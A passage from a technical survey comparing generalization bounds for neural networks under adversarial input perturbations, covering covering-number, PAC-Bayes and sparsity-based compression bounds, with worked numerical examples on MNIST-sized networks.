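Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (R + ε) M_1 ⋯ M_L/√n for the worst data set and a suitable activation. They use the identity as the activation, which makes the network linear. The argument for a single unit gives the same result for ReLU networks. Put w in one row of the first matrix, M_j in one corner of each later matrix, and zeros everywhere else. The network then computes M_2 ⋯ M_L s(⟨w, x⟩). If all n inputs equal the same x with label −1 and the attack is ℓ_2, the complexity of the margins is at least

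(R + ε) M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L / (2√(2n)).

Under an ℓ_∞ attack, R + ε becomes R + ε√d when the entries of x all have the same size. The paper's appendix derives a dimension factor of this kind, but the stated theorem omits it.

The upper and lower bounds are far apart. Consider a network with layers of 784, 100, 100 and 1 units, which has 88,500 weights, and let every M_j be 1. For R = 10, n = 60,000 and an ℓ_2 attack of radius 0.1, the upper bound is 436 and the lower bound is 0.015. The gap comes mostly from the square root of the number of weights, which appears only in the upper bound. This factor isn't due to the attack, since the upper bound still contains h at ε = 0, whereas the bound of Golowich and colleagues for ordinary complexity grows only like R√L times the same product of norms.

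The paper describes its bound for one hidden layer as strictly tighter than that of Awasthi and colleagues, because Dudley's integral removes the factor √log n. The rate in n is better, but the new bound has a factor of 24√(log 6), about 32, where the older one has √(log(36n)), which is 3.8 for n = 60,000. The older bound is therefore about eight times smaller when the products of norms are equal. They aren't always equal, because Awasthi and colleagues limit each hidden unit separately.

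Mustafa, Lei and Kloft used a different method to compute the covering number of an adversarial class in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2022). According to Xiao, Sun and Luo, the bounds from both 2022 approaches were still notably larger than their non-adversarial counterparts.

### A smaller cover that holds at every input

*Bridging the Gap* removed the square root of the number of weights. Xiao and colleagues introduced the uniform covering number, a variant meant to be compatible with attacked inputs and yet as economical as the covers in ordinary proofs. Let τ_i limit the spectral norm of layer i, let b_i limit the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and let B be the largest Euclidean norm of any attacked training input. For a loss with values in [0, 1] and slope at most 1, the robust generalization gap is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

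(B/√n) · τ_1 τ_2 ⋯ τ_L · ( Σ_i (b_i/τ_i)^{2/3} )^{3/2} + √( log(1/δ)/n ).

Width and input dimension appear explicitly only in the logarithm, as log(dh).

Such a cover exists by a sampling argument due to Maurey. Suppose the absolute values of a matrix's entries add up to at most b. We draw k entries at random, each with probability proportional to its absolute value, and average k matrices that each have a single nonzero entry ±b in the drawn position. This average equals the original matrix in expectation, and its expected squared Frobenius distance from the original is at most b²/k, so at least one such average lies within b/√k. For matrices with N entries, there are at most (2N)^k such averages, whatever the original weights are. Reaching distance δ requires k ≈ b²/δ², so the logarithm of the cover's size is about (b²/δ²) log(2N).

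The number of entries now appears inside a logarithm. For one unit with 784 inputs, b = 1 and δ = 1/2, there are at most 1,568⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹² averages. If the weights are constrained only to have Euclidean norm at most 1, comparing volumes shows that any cover at distance 1/2 has at least 2^784 elements.

The bound now follows in three steps.

1. Replace the layers one at a time at the shared input x̄, as before. Replacing layer i changes the output by at most δ_i B times the product of the other spectral norms. (The sampled matrices may exceed the spectral limit τ_i, but one can swap each for a nearby allowed matrix at the cost of a factor 2.)
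2. Choose the δ_i to make the whole cover as small as possible for a total error ζ. The minimum of Σ b_i²/δ_i² under this condition is B² (τ_1 ⋯ τ_L)² ( Σ (b_i/τ_i)^{2/3} )³/ζ².
3. The square root of this expression is proportional to 1/ζ, so Dudley's integral adds only a logarithm of n.

The cover doesn't depend on the training inputs, so it remains valid when the attack changes them. The argument depends only on B, not on the shape of the attack ball.

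Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust and ordinary generalization have nearly the same complexity, because their formula matches the theorem of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. However, the ordinary theorem uses the (2,1) norm by rows, whereas theirs uses the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. For a row of 784 equal weights with Euclidean norm 1, the (2,1) norm is 1 and the absolute values add up to 28. A factor that no longer appears in the formula can therefore still enter through b_i when the weights are dense. The volume comparison shows that if only the Euclidean norms of the rows are bounded, a cover accurate at every input must have a size exponential in the dimension.

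### PAC-Bayes without an assumption on gradients

Farnia and colleagues proved PAC-Bayes bounds for specific attacks, assuming that gradients have norm at least κ everywhere near the data. Xiao, Sun and Luo removed this assumption and proved a bound for the exact worst-case loss of ReLU networks.

Both proofs add random noise to the trained weights and ask how much the predictions change. Without an attack, a weight perturbation bound answers the question. If the noise matrix U_i in layer i has spectral norm at most ‖W_i‖_2/L, replacing the layers one at a time shows that the output at x changes by at most

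e · ‖x‖_2 · Π · Σ_i ‖U_i‖_2/‖W_i‖_2,

where Π is the product of the spectral norms. The number e ≈ 2.718 comes from L layers that each grow by a factor of at most 1 + 1/L.

Under attack, the original network's scores at its worst input can be far from the noisy network's scores at its own worst input, even when the noise is small. Suppose there are two classes and a single input u, which the attacker can move from 0 by up to 0.1 in either direction. The true class has score 10.01u + 1 and the other class has score 10u. The margin is 1 + 0.01u, so the attacker chooses u = −0.1, where the true class scores −0.001. If noise changes the weight 10.01 to 9.99, the margin becomes 1 − 0.01u, so the attacker chooses u = 0.1, where the true class scores 1.999. A change of 0.02 in one weight has therefore moved the true class's score by 2.

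The worst-case margin, however, is 0.999 in both cases, so Xiao, Sun and Luo rewrote the proof in terms of margins. By the comparison inequality, the worst-case margins of the original and noisy networks differ by at most the difference between their margins at one shared input in the attack ball. The ordinary perturbation bound applies at that input, whose ℓ_2 norm is at most R + ε for an ℓ_2 attack, even if the attacked input jumps when the noise is added.

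The remaining calculation is the ordinary one. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and dividing another by it changes nothing, so all the layers may have the same spectral norm. If no layer has more than h units, Gaussian noise of standard deviation ξ has spectral norm of order ξ√(h log(Lh)). The margin γ then allows a ξ of order

γ · Π^{1/L} / ( (R + ε) Π L √(h log(Lh)) ).

Inserting this ξ into the KL term gives the bound. Up to a constant, and leaving out a smaller logarithmic term, the error rate under attack exceeds the share of training examples with worst-case margin at most γ by at most

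( (R + ε) L √(h log(Lh)) / (γ√n) ) · Π · √( Σ_i ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖_2² ).

At ε = 0 this is the bound that Neyshabur and colleagues proved for ordinary networks. It lacks the factor 1 + C in the bound for the fast gradient method, which was 51 in the earlier example, and is smaller even though it covers the strongest attack in the ball and therefore every weaker one. It also allows the ReLU, which the earlier theorem excluded. The same framework extends to residual networks and to attacks not defined by an ℓ_r ball.

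Xiao, Sun and Luo infer that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds were artefacts of the proofs, and that they can't explain why robust generalization is poor in practice. They suspect the cause is instead the larger weight norms of adversarially trained networks. The claim about artefacts is well supported, since the terms did disappear under a better proof. But two upper bounds of the same form don't show that the generalization gaps themselves behave alike, especially when both bounds are far above 1.

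### How the bounds compare

The following table leaves out constants, the margin γ and logarithms of n. Every bound also has a factor 1/√n, and h is the largest layer size, including the input.

| Upper bound | Depth | Width and input dimension | Weights | Inputs and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | fixed | √(dm) | WΛ | D(R_r + ε) |
| Weight cover, Frobenius norms | √(L log L) | h | product of Frobenius norms | D(R_r + ε) |
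| Weight cover, row norms | √(L log L) | h | product of largest row ℓ_1 norms | R_r + ε |
| Uniform cover | L^{3/2} for similar layers | log(dh) | product of spectral norms, times a typical b_i/τ_i | largest Euclidean norm after the attack |
| PAC-Bayes | L^{3/2} for similar layers | √(h log(Lh)) | product of spectral norms, times a typical ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm | R + ε for ℓ_2, otherwise D(R_r + ε) |

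The explicit factors alone don't determine which bound is smallest, because the norms also grow with width. The next table compares the bounds for networks with five 100 × 100 layers, each with spectral norm 1. In each network, the layers are all matrices with one nonzero entry, all identity matrices, or all dense orthogonal matrices with entries 0.1 and −0.1. The table gives the product of the depth, width and weight factors, again without logarithms, and includes the ordinary bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky for comparison.

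| Bound | One nonzero entry | Identity | Dense orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cover, Frobenius norms | 220 | 22 million | 22 million |
| Weight cover, row norms | 220 | 220 | 22 million |
| Uniform cover | 11 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| PAC-Bayes | 110 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Ordinary bound, no attack | 11 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The uniform-cover bound matches the ordinary bound for sparse matrices and is √h = 10 times larger for dense ones. PAC-Bayes has the opposite pattern. In the last two columns, the weight-cover bound with Frobenius norms grows tenfold with each extra layer, although those layers don't stretch any input. With row norms, the weight-cover bound does well on the identity, and under an ℓ_∞ attack it also has the advantage of measuring inputs by their largest coordinate. So a learner who wants the smallest guarantee should split the failure probability among several of these bounds,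 compute each for the trained network, and keep the best.

### Where the factor √d goes

A bound with only log(dh) in it seems to contradict the lower bound of Yin and colleagues, which grows like √d under ℓ_∞ attacks. The resolution is in the input norm. Since an ℓ_∞ attack can move the input a Euclidean distance of ε√d, the largest Euclidean norm after the attack is up to R + ε√d, and the uniform cover gives

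((R + ε√d)/√n) · τ_1 ⋯ τ_L · ( Σ_i (b_i/τ_i)^{2/3} )^{3/2}.

The lower bound is a constant times (R + ε√d)/√n times the product of the spectral norms. The bound in *Bridging the Gap* contains the same √d, but includes it in the symbol for the input size. The factor D also includes √d in the PAC-Bayes bound and in the weight cover with Frobenius norms. Under ℓ_2 attacks, the input norm grows only to R + ε, so no √d appears.

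For images at the usual attack strengths, the attack raises the input factor modestly. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 pixel values, so an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 8/255 has a Euclidean norm of at most 1.7. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the image has a Euclidean norm of 27.7, and the attack raises the input factor by about 6%. On MNIST with ε = 0.1 and R = 10, the increase is 28%.

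The √d in the upper bound isn't always necessary. For a single linear layer whose absolute weights add up to at most b, the uniform cover gives an attack term of order ε√d · b/√n. The exact calculation for linear classifiers gives at most εb/(2√n), with no dimension factor. For d = 784, the uniform cover overstates the attack term by a factor of 56, even without counting its constants and logarithms. It measures the weights by their ℓ_1 norm, which is large for dense weights, and the attack by its Euclidean length, which is large in high dimension. The row-norm version of the weight cover pairs ℓ_1 norms with ℓ_∞ attacks, but its bound grows with the square root of the number of weights. None of the bounds here combines the correct pairing of norms with only a logarithmic dependence on the size of a deep network.

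## Compressing classifiers with approximately sparse weights

For ℓ_∞ attacks on deep networks, the bounds in the previous section either use mismatched norms for the weights and the attack or grow with the square root of the number of weights. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (Balda, Behboodi and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems when a few weights in each layer account for most of the layer's total weight magnitude. The proof adapts a method that Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) introduced for ordinary risk in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. The method replaces the trained classifier with a simpler one that has almost the same margins, then counts the possible simpler classifiers.

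### Counting a finite set of classifiers

Let G be a finite set of classifiers, fixed before anyone sees the training data. For a single g in G, the training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error exceeds it by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Adding up these probabilities over G shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every g in G satisfies

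error of g ≤ training error of g + √( (log|G| + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Training usually returns a classifier f outside G. But suppose the margin of some g in G is within γ of the margin of f on every training example. Wherever g makes a training error, its margin is at most 0, so the margin of f is at most γ. The error of g is therefore at most the share of training examples on which f has margin at most γ, plus the square root above.

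The choice of g may depend on the training data in any way, and we don't need to be able to compute it. If each member of G is specified by q numbers, each with r possible values, then log|G| is q log r. For 100 weights with 1,000 possible values each, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.076.

In their statement of the theorem, Arora and colleagues require each score, rather than the margin, to change by at most γ. The margin can then change by up to 2γ, so the training term should use 2γ.

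Compression gives a short proof of the PAC-Bayes bound for ordinary networks. If we remove all singular values of a matrix W below a fraction τ of the largest, the remaining rank is at most 1/τ² times the stable rank, ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖_2². An h × h matrix of rank k is the product of an h × k matrix and a k × h matrix, which have 2hk entries in total, so a low rank means fewer parameters to count.

Like the Rademacher complexity bound, the counting argument works for worst-case losses, so Balda and colleagues require g to match the worst-case margins of f to within γ. The adversarial risk of g is then at most the share of training examples on which the worst-case margin of f is at most γ, plus the same square root. If the match fails on a fraction α of the training examples, the bound grows by α.

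### Random sampling and random projection

For a linear classifier under an ℓ_∞ attack, the worst-case margin is y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖_1. A compressed weight vector ŵ must therefore preserve both the score and the ℓ_1 norm. Balda and colleagues assume that every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and scale the weights so that ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1.

Arora and colleagues compress a linear classifier by randomly sampling its weights, in the setting where there is no attack and the weight vector and inputs have Euclidean length 1. They keep weight i with probability 8w_i²/γ² and divide each kept weight by that probability, so the expected score at any input is unchanged. The expected number of kept weights is at most 8/γ² in any dimension, and the score at a given input changes by more than γ with probability at most 1/8.

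This rule works badly for inputs whose coordinates are all near 1. The variance of the score can reach γ²/8 times the squared length of the input, and that length is then about √d. Balda and colleagues instead keep weight i with probability

p_i = (1 + ε)² |w_i| / (αγ²).

Dividing each kept weight by p_i preserves ⟨w, x⟩ and ‖w‖_1 on average. The variance of the attacked margin is at most Σ (w_i²/p_i)(|x_i| + ε)², which is at most αγ², so by Chebyshev's inequality the margin at a given input moves by more than γ with probability at most α.

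A smaller α requires more weights. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap is at most α + √((1 + ε)²/(αγ²n)), and setting α = ((1 + ε)²/(γ²n))^{1/3} makes the two terms equal. The bound then shrinks like n^{−1/3}, so halving it takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times at a rate of n^{−1/2}. For ε = γ = 0.1 and n = 60,000, α is 0.126 and the bound is 0.25 before logarithmic factors. The expected number of kept weights can then be as high as 958, more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so the method may not compress at all.

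Arora and colleagues remove the failure probability by using a random linear transformation fixed before seeing the data. Projecting w onto k random directions nearly preserves its inner products with all the training inputs at once, but it doesn't preserve the ℓ_1 norm. For example, if d = 784, k = 100 and w = (1, 0, …, 0), projecting w and mapping the result back leaves the first weight near 1 but gives each of the other 783 weights a random value of typical size 0.08. The ℓ_1 norm rises from 1 to about 63, so an attack of radius 0.1 can lower the score by more than 6 instead of 0.1. Balda and colleagues saw no way to preserve both the inner products and the norm by projection without a further assumption, so they assumed approximate sparsity.

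### Keeping the largest weights

The effective sparsity of a vector is

‖w‖_{1/2} / ‖w‖_1 = (Σ √|w_i|)² / Σ |w_i|,

and w is effectively s̄-sparse if this ratio is at most s̄. A vector with s equal nonzero weights has effective sparsity s. The vector (0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04) has no zeros, but its effective sparsity is 1.8² = 3.24. For 784 weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the ratio is 32. Independent Gaussian weights, a common starting point for training, have a ratio of about 0.85d, or 664 for d = 784.

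Now keep the s largest weights and set the rest to zero. Let A be the sum of the square roots of the kept weights and B the same sum for the dropped ones, ignoring signs. No dropped weight is larger than any kept weight, so its square root is at most A/s. The dropped weights therefore add up to at most AB/s. Since AB ≤ (A + B)²/4, the ℓ_1 error is at most

‖w‖_{1/2} / (4s) ≤ s̄‖w‖_1 / (4s).

A vector of 2s equal weights attains this bound, because dropping half of them removes half of the ℓ_1 norm.

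The worst-case margin changes by at most (1 + ε) times the ℓ_1 error. The 1 comes from the score, since no input coordinate exceeds 1, and the ε comes from the attack term. With ‖w‖_1 = 1, s̄ = 20 and ε = γ = 0.1, the change is at most 1.1 × 20/(4s), which stays within γ if we keep s = 55 weights.

The set G must be finite, so the kept weights also need rounding. Balda and colleagues allow half of γ for dropping weights and half for rounding. This doubles the number of kept weights to 110, each rounded to a multiple of γ/(s(1 + ε)), or about 0.0008. Their theorem bounds the gap, up to constants and logarithms, by

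√( (1 + ε)s̄ / (γn) ).

For n = 60,000, this is 0.061. For a complete bound, we count the ways to choose 110 of 784 positions and one of 2,421 values for each. Then log|G| is 315 + 857 = 1,172, and the square root in the counting bound is 0.099 for δ = 0.01. The published count omits the choice of positions, which contributes a logarithm of d.

With the same numbers, rounding all 784 weights without dropping any gives 0.24. The norm-based bound for linear classifiers with ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 gives 0.34, including its confidence term. Sparsity therefore noticeably improves the guarantee in this example. As the margin γ shrinks, the theorem's bound grows only like 1/√γ, whereas the norm-based bound grows like 1/γ.

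### Compressing a weight matrix

Each row of a weight matrix W holds the incoming weights of one unit. Balda and colleagues measure W by its ℓ_∞ operator norm, which is the largest ℓ_1 norm of any row. As in the tree transform, this norm limits how much a layer can enlarge a change in its inputs. Replacing W with Ŵ changes each output by at most the norm of W − Ŵ times the largest absolute input coordinate. Both bounds hold for the ReLU and any other activation with slope at most 1.

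The effective joint sparsity of W is the sum of the ℓ_1 norms of its rows divided by the largest of them. Four rows with ℓ_1 norms 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have joint sparsity 2, and four rows with equal norms have joint sparsity 4. (The paper stores each unit's weights in a column, so it defines the quantity by columns.)

Suppose W has norm 1 and joint sparsity at most s̄₂, and each of its rows has effective sparsity at most s̄₁. The algorithm compresses W with an error of at most τ in three steps.

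1. Keep the 3s̄₂/τ rows with the largest ℓ_1 norms and set the others to zero. All the row norms add up to at most s̄₂, so no dropped row can have a norm above τ/3.
2. In each kept row, keep the 3s̄₁/(4τ) largest weights. By the inequality for vectors, the ℓ_1 error in each row is at most τ/3.
3. Replace the result with the nearest member of a finite cover, at a distance of at most τ/3.

Errors in different rows do not add up, because the norm depends only on the row with the largest error. The compressed matrix has at most 9s̄₁s̄₂/(4τ²) nonzero weights. The logarithm of the number of possible compressed matrices is this count times a factor that depends only logarithmically on the layer's size.

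For a layer with 1,024 inputs, 500 units, s̄₁ = 10 and s̄₂ = 5, the algorithm with tolerance τ = 0.3 keeps 50 rows and 25 weights in each, or 1,250 of the 512,000 weights. At τ = 0.03, it keeps all 500 rows and 250 weights in each, or 125,000 weights.

### The theorem for networks

For a ReLU network without biases, dividing each weight matrix by its norm leaves the predictions unchanged and divides all the scores by the product of the norms. Balda and colleagues rescale every layer to norm 1 this way, so γ is a margin measured after rescaling and includes the product of norms that appears in the other bounds.

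Let the network have L weight matrices, and let a_j be the product s̄₁s̄₂ for layer j. If ε < γ/4, the adversarial risk of the compressed network is at most the share of training examples on which the original network has a worst-case margin of at most γ, plus, up to constants and logarithms,

√(L/n) · (1 + γ/2 − ε)/(γ/2 − 2ε) · Σ_j √a_j.

The attacker may choose different inputs for the original and compressed networks, and these can differ by up to 2ε in each coordinate. Each layer passes this error on without enlarging it and adds its own compression error. Each score may change by at most γ/2, so that the margin changes by at most γ. This leaves a total of γ/2 − 2ε for the compression errors, which is divided among the layers in proportion to √a_j.

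The condition ε < γ/4 ensures that some error is left to share. It is a consequence of comparing the networks at different attacked inputs. The comparison inequality from the previous section lets us compare them at the same attacked input, so the initial error is zero. The condition then disappears, and the factor in the middle of the bound becomes (1 + γ/2 + ε)/(γ/2). For γ = 1 the factors are:

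| Attack radius | Published factor | Factor with a shared input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | infinite | 3.5 |

Most of the apparent cost of the attack in the published theorem is therefore an artefact of the proof.

Balda and colleagues describe the factor √L as seemingly unavoidable. For L similar layers, the sum contributes another factor of L, so the bound grows like L^{3/2}, as the uniform-cover and PAC-Bayes bounds do. Dividing the error among the layers in proportion to the cube roots of the a_j replaces √L · Σ √a_j with (Σ a_j^{1/3})^{3/2}, which is never larger and is smaller when the a_j differ. With a_j equal to 1,000, 1 and 1, the value falls from 58 to 42.

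The theorem's bound has no explicit factor for the input dimension or the number of classes, but both can affect it through the sparsity measures. If the weights are dense and the rows have similar norms, a_j is close to the number of weights in the layer, and the bound again grows like the square root of that number. The output layer has one row per class, so its joint sparsity can be as large as K.

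### The MNIST experiment

Balda and colleagues tracked these quantities while training a ReLU network on MNIST images preprocessed into 1,024 inputs. The network's layers had 1,024, 500, 150 and 10 units. They used unaltered images for the first half of the training time, then added attacked images, slowly raising the ℓ_∞ radius from 0.05 to 0.2. They estimated the adversarial risk with ten steps of projected gradient descent at radius 0.2.

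Ordinary training did not improve the bound. Once adversarial training began, the bound and the estimated adversarial risk both fell, and the weights tended to become sparser by both measures. Balda and colleagues concluded that inducing sparsity improves robustness and generalization. The experiment doesn't test this, because they changed the training images and never varied sparsity separately. They also compared the bound with the adversarial risk, but the bound's sparsity term concerns the gap between the risk on training data and the risk on new data. Adversarial training should lower the adversarial risk even if this gap stays the same.

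The theorem also cannot certify this network at radius 0.2, where it requires γ > 0.8. In the paper's definition, the network has no biases and applies a ReLU to its outputs as well. After rescaling, every score on an unattacked image lies between 0 and 1, so no margin exceeds 1. The attacker can subtract 0.2x from an input x, leaving 0.8x. Because the network uses ReLUs and has no biases, this multiplies all its scores by 0.8, so no worst-case margin exceeds 0.8. Every training example therefore counts as an error in the theorem, and the bound is vacuous however sparse the weights are. The same argument applies to every larger radius.

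If the output layer had no ReLU, the scores could be negative and the limit on the worst-case margin would be 1.6, so this argument would not rule out the condition. But rescaling makes margins small. If the three weight matrices each had norm 10, for example, rescaling would shrink a margin of 20 to 0.02, and the theorem would require ε < 0.005.

Using a shared attacked input removes the condition, but the sparsity requirement is still demanding. With γ = 0.5, ε = 0.2, n = 60,000 and three layers, the middle factor is 5.8. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound can be below 1 only if √a_j averages less than about 8 per layer. In the first layer, √a_j would be 716 if all the weights were equal.

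### From the compressed classifier to the trained one

The compression theorems' main limitation is that they bound the adversarial risk of the compressed classifier, not the trained one. The two have similar margins on the training examples but can still behave differently on new ones. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and compare it to that of PAC-Bayes bounds for randomly perturbed weights. They also note that it doesn't apply when the two classifiers have similar losses on every possible input.

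Keeping the largest weights falls under this exception. The error estimates of Balda and colleagues hold for all inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1, including those outside the training set. So if an attack fools f on a new input, the compressed classifier g has a worst-case margin of at most γ on that input. The counting argument bounds how often g's worst-case margin is this small. Comparing f and g on the training data then shows that the adversarial risk of f is at most the share of training examples on which its worst-case margin is at most 2γ, plus the same gap term.

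A guarantee for the trained classifier thus requires margins twice as large. In the linear example, the gap term remains 0.099, but the training term counts every example with an attacked margin of 0.2 or less, rather than 0.1 or less. The user could instead deploy the 110-weight classifier and rely on the original guarantee.

This step does not work directly for random sampling, where the compression can fail at any given input with probability α.

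### Sparsity in the activations

*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) studies sparsity in a network's activations rather than its weights. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and if that input is far enough below zero, a small attack can't activate the unit. Under such attacks, the network behaves like a smaller one without that unit, even if no weight is zero.

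The network f(x) = s(x) − s(−3x), where s is the ReLU, has a score of 1 at x = 1. Its first-layer weights have spectral norm √10 and its output weights have Euclidean norm √2. The product of these norms bounds the slope by about 4.5, which guarantees a positive score for shifts of up to 0.22. But the second unit's input is −3, so the unit stays inactive until x has moved by 1. While it is inactive, the first layer's only active weight is 1, so the slope bound falls to √2. The guaranteed radius then rises to 0.71, compared with a true radius of 1.

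The method requires choosing which inactive units to ignore. Ignoring more of them reduces the matrix norms, but the guarantee holds only for attacks too weak to activate any ignored unit. Muthukumar and Sulam give an efficient search for the best trade-off. For typical networks, they report a sensitivity limit two to three times smaller than the one from the full matrices.

They also bound the robust generalization gap for ℓ_2 attacks, and this result covers the trained network itself. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap is at most

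√( number of weights / n ) + (1 + ε)/(γn) · (product of layer norms for the reduced network).

The attack radius appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n in the bounds of Yin, Awasthi and their colleagues. However, the square root makes the bound vacuous when there are many more weights than examples, as Muthukumar and Sulam acknowledge. The network in the MNIST experiment has 588,500 weights, so with 60,000 examples the square root is 3.1.

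The sparsity level must also work for every training example and for n additional unlabelled examples, so a single input with few safely inactive units can remove the benefit. Muthukumar and Sulam conjecture that combining their sensitivity analysis with other proof techniques would remove the dependence on the number of weights. Their results support the idea that sparse activations make a network less sensitive near particular inputs, but don't yet give a useful generalization guarantee for large networks.

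### When sparsity makes attacks stronger

Later evidence shows that sparse weights do not always make networks robust. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which a few units or a few singular values dominate each layer. Such networks are easy to prune or to approximate with low-rank matrices. But if the Frobenius norm stays fixed, concentrating the weights raises the operator norms, which increases the largest effect an attack can have.

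For example, a 100 × 100 identity matrix and a matrix with a single nonzero singular value of 10 both have Frobenius norm 10. Either matrix maps random noise of length 1 to a vector with a typical length of about 1. An attacker can choose a perturbation of length 1 that the second matrix stretches to length 10, but the identity leaves any perturbation at length 1. Arora and colleagues linked low stable rank to better compression and to resistance against random noise. That resistance does not extend to attacks, because an attacker can aim at the dominant direction.

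In one set of experiments, Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers with a group-lasso penalty, which pushes whole rows of weights toward zero. They fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The accuracies, in percent, are for ℓ_∞ attacks of radius 2/255.

| Penalty strength | ViT, attacked | ViT, unattacked | Swin, attacked | Swin, unattacked |
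|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3 | 92.0 | 38.4 | 88.9 |
| 0.005 | 36.9 | 92.1 | 35.7 | 88.7 |
| 0.01 | 21.9 | 89.3 | 32.6 | 88.0 |
| 0.05 | 12.3 | 87.3 | 15.5 | 88.1 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 82.9 | 8.3 | 87.5 |

The Swin Transformer's accuracy under attack fell by 30 points while its ordinary accuracy barely changed, so a general loss of quality can't explain the drop. Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks, and it persisted under adversarial training. There were exceptions at weak penalties. A standard group lasso, for example, slightly improved a residual network's robustness, probably because it also shrank the weights, but the harm from concentration outweighed this benefit as the penalty grew.

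The theorem of Balda and colleagues bounds the robust generalization gap, not robustness itself, so these experiments do not refute it. But they do count against treating the theorem as evidence that sparsity in general improves robustness.

The theorem's two kinds of sparsity affect the bound differently once we account for rescaling. When γ is small and the two networks share an attacked input, the bound for a given layer is proportional to √(s̄₁s̄₂)/γ. Rescaling divides γ by the layer's norm, so for a fixed original margin the bound is proportional to the norm times √(s̄₁s̄₂). The following 100 × 100 matrices all have Frobenius norm 10.

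| Matrix | Largest row ℓ_1 norm | s̄₁ | s̄₂ | Norm times √(s̄₁s̄₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One row of ones, the rest zero | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Moving all the weight into one row leaves the complexity term unchanged, but an ℓ_∞ attack can then shift the input to that row's unit ten times as far. Sparsity within the rows reduces both the complexity term and the effect of the attack.

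An experiment by Barsbey and colleagues on small fully connected networks fits this calculation. They trained with a penalty that concentrated the rows and added an ℓ_1 penalty on individual weights. Under ℓ_∞ attacks, the ℓ_1 penalty could compensate for the harm from concentration. It did not when they concentrated the singular values instead and tested with ℓ_2 attacks.

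## How large the bounds are for trained networks

Most of the bounds for deep networks are far above 1, even for a small network. One example is a network that separates even from odd digits in MNIST, with layers of 784, 100, 100 and 1 units, which give three weight matrices and 88,500 weights. The norms below are plausible round numbers, not measurements, and all rows within a layer are assumed to have equal norms.

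| Matrix | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | ℓ_1 norm of each row | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 4 | 400 |
| Output | 2 | 2 | 16 | 16 |

The 60,000 training images have pixel values between 0 and 1 and Euclidean norm at most 10. An ℓ_∞ attack of radius 0.1 can raise that norm to 12.8. The next table gives the amount each bound adds to the training loss for a margin γ, excluding the confidence term of 0.02.

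| Bound | Complexity term | Missing from the number |
|---|---|---|
| Tree transform | 8.4/γ | nothing |
| Weight cover, Frobenius norms | 55,000/γ | nothing |
| Weight cover, row norms | 61,000/γ | nothing |
| Uniform cover | 430/γ | a constant and logarithms |
| PAC-Bayes | 360/γ | a constant |
| Compression of sparse weights | at least 2 + 2,900/γ | a constant and logarithms |

A larger γ shrinks the complexity term C/γ but can increase the ramp loss, which is at least 1 − m/γ for an example with positive margin m. The bound can therefore be below 1 only if C is smaller than the average positive margin. In this network, three layers of spectral norm 2 map an image of norm 10 to an output of norm at most 80, so no margin exceeds 80. C is larger than that in both weight-cover bounds, so they are vacuous for every γ.

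The tree transform could in principle give a bound below 1, but its training loss uses transformed margins, and their average must exceed 8.4. The transform can lower a margin by up to 0.1 × 10 × 4 × 16 = 64, so an average that high is unlikely unless training controlled the transformed loss directly.

The uniform cover and PAC-Bayes bounds would be under 1 only if their hidden constants were below about 0.2. Constants that small would be surprising. Filling in the constants from the PAC-Bayes proof, with a sharp estimate of the noise, gives roughly 1,600/γ instead of 360/γ.

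The published compression theorem doesn't apply here because its condition on ε requires γ above 256. The table uses the version with a shared attacked input and the smallest sparsity values that these norms allow. The semidefinite bound covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the bound for the fast gradient method needs a lower limit on the gradient, which the norms don't determine.

The attack contributes little to these large values. Setting ε = 0 would lower the tree-transform term from 8.4/γ to 7.0/γ, and the attack raises the input factors of the other bounds by 10% to 28%.

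In several of these bounds, the number of weights matters more than the product of norms when the network has only three layers, but the product of norms matters more in deeper networks. Adding five more copies of the middle layer multiplies the product of spectral norms by 32, the product of row norms by 1,024 and the product of Frobenius norms by 3,125. The tree-transform term then rises from 8.4/γ to about 13,000/γ, and only a factor of 1.5 comes from its explicit dependence on depth.

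### Tight rates and loose values

A bound can have the right rate and still be too large to be useful. The upper and lower bounds for limited Frobenius norms depend on n and the product of norms in the same way, but in this example the upper bound is about 28,000 and the lower bound is about 0.92.

Closing this gap would not be enough to make the risk bound small. If the upper bound fell to 0.92, the term in the risk bound would still be 1.8/γ, and the lower bound grows with the same product of norms as layers are added. A small risk bound for a deep network therefore requires better constants and either a different measure of the network or much smaller norms.

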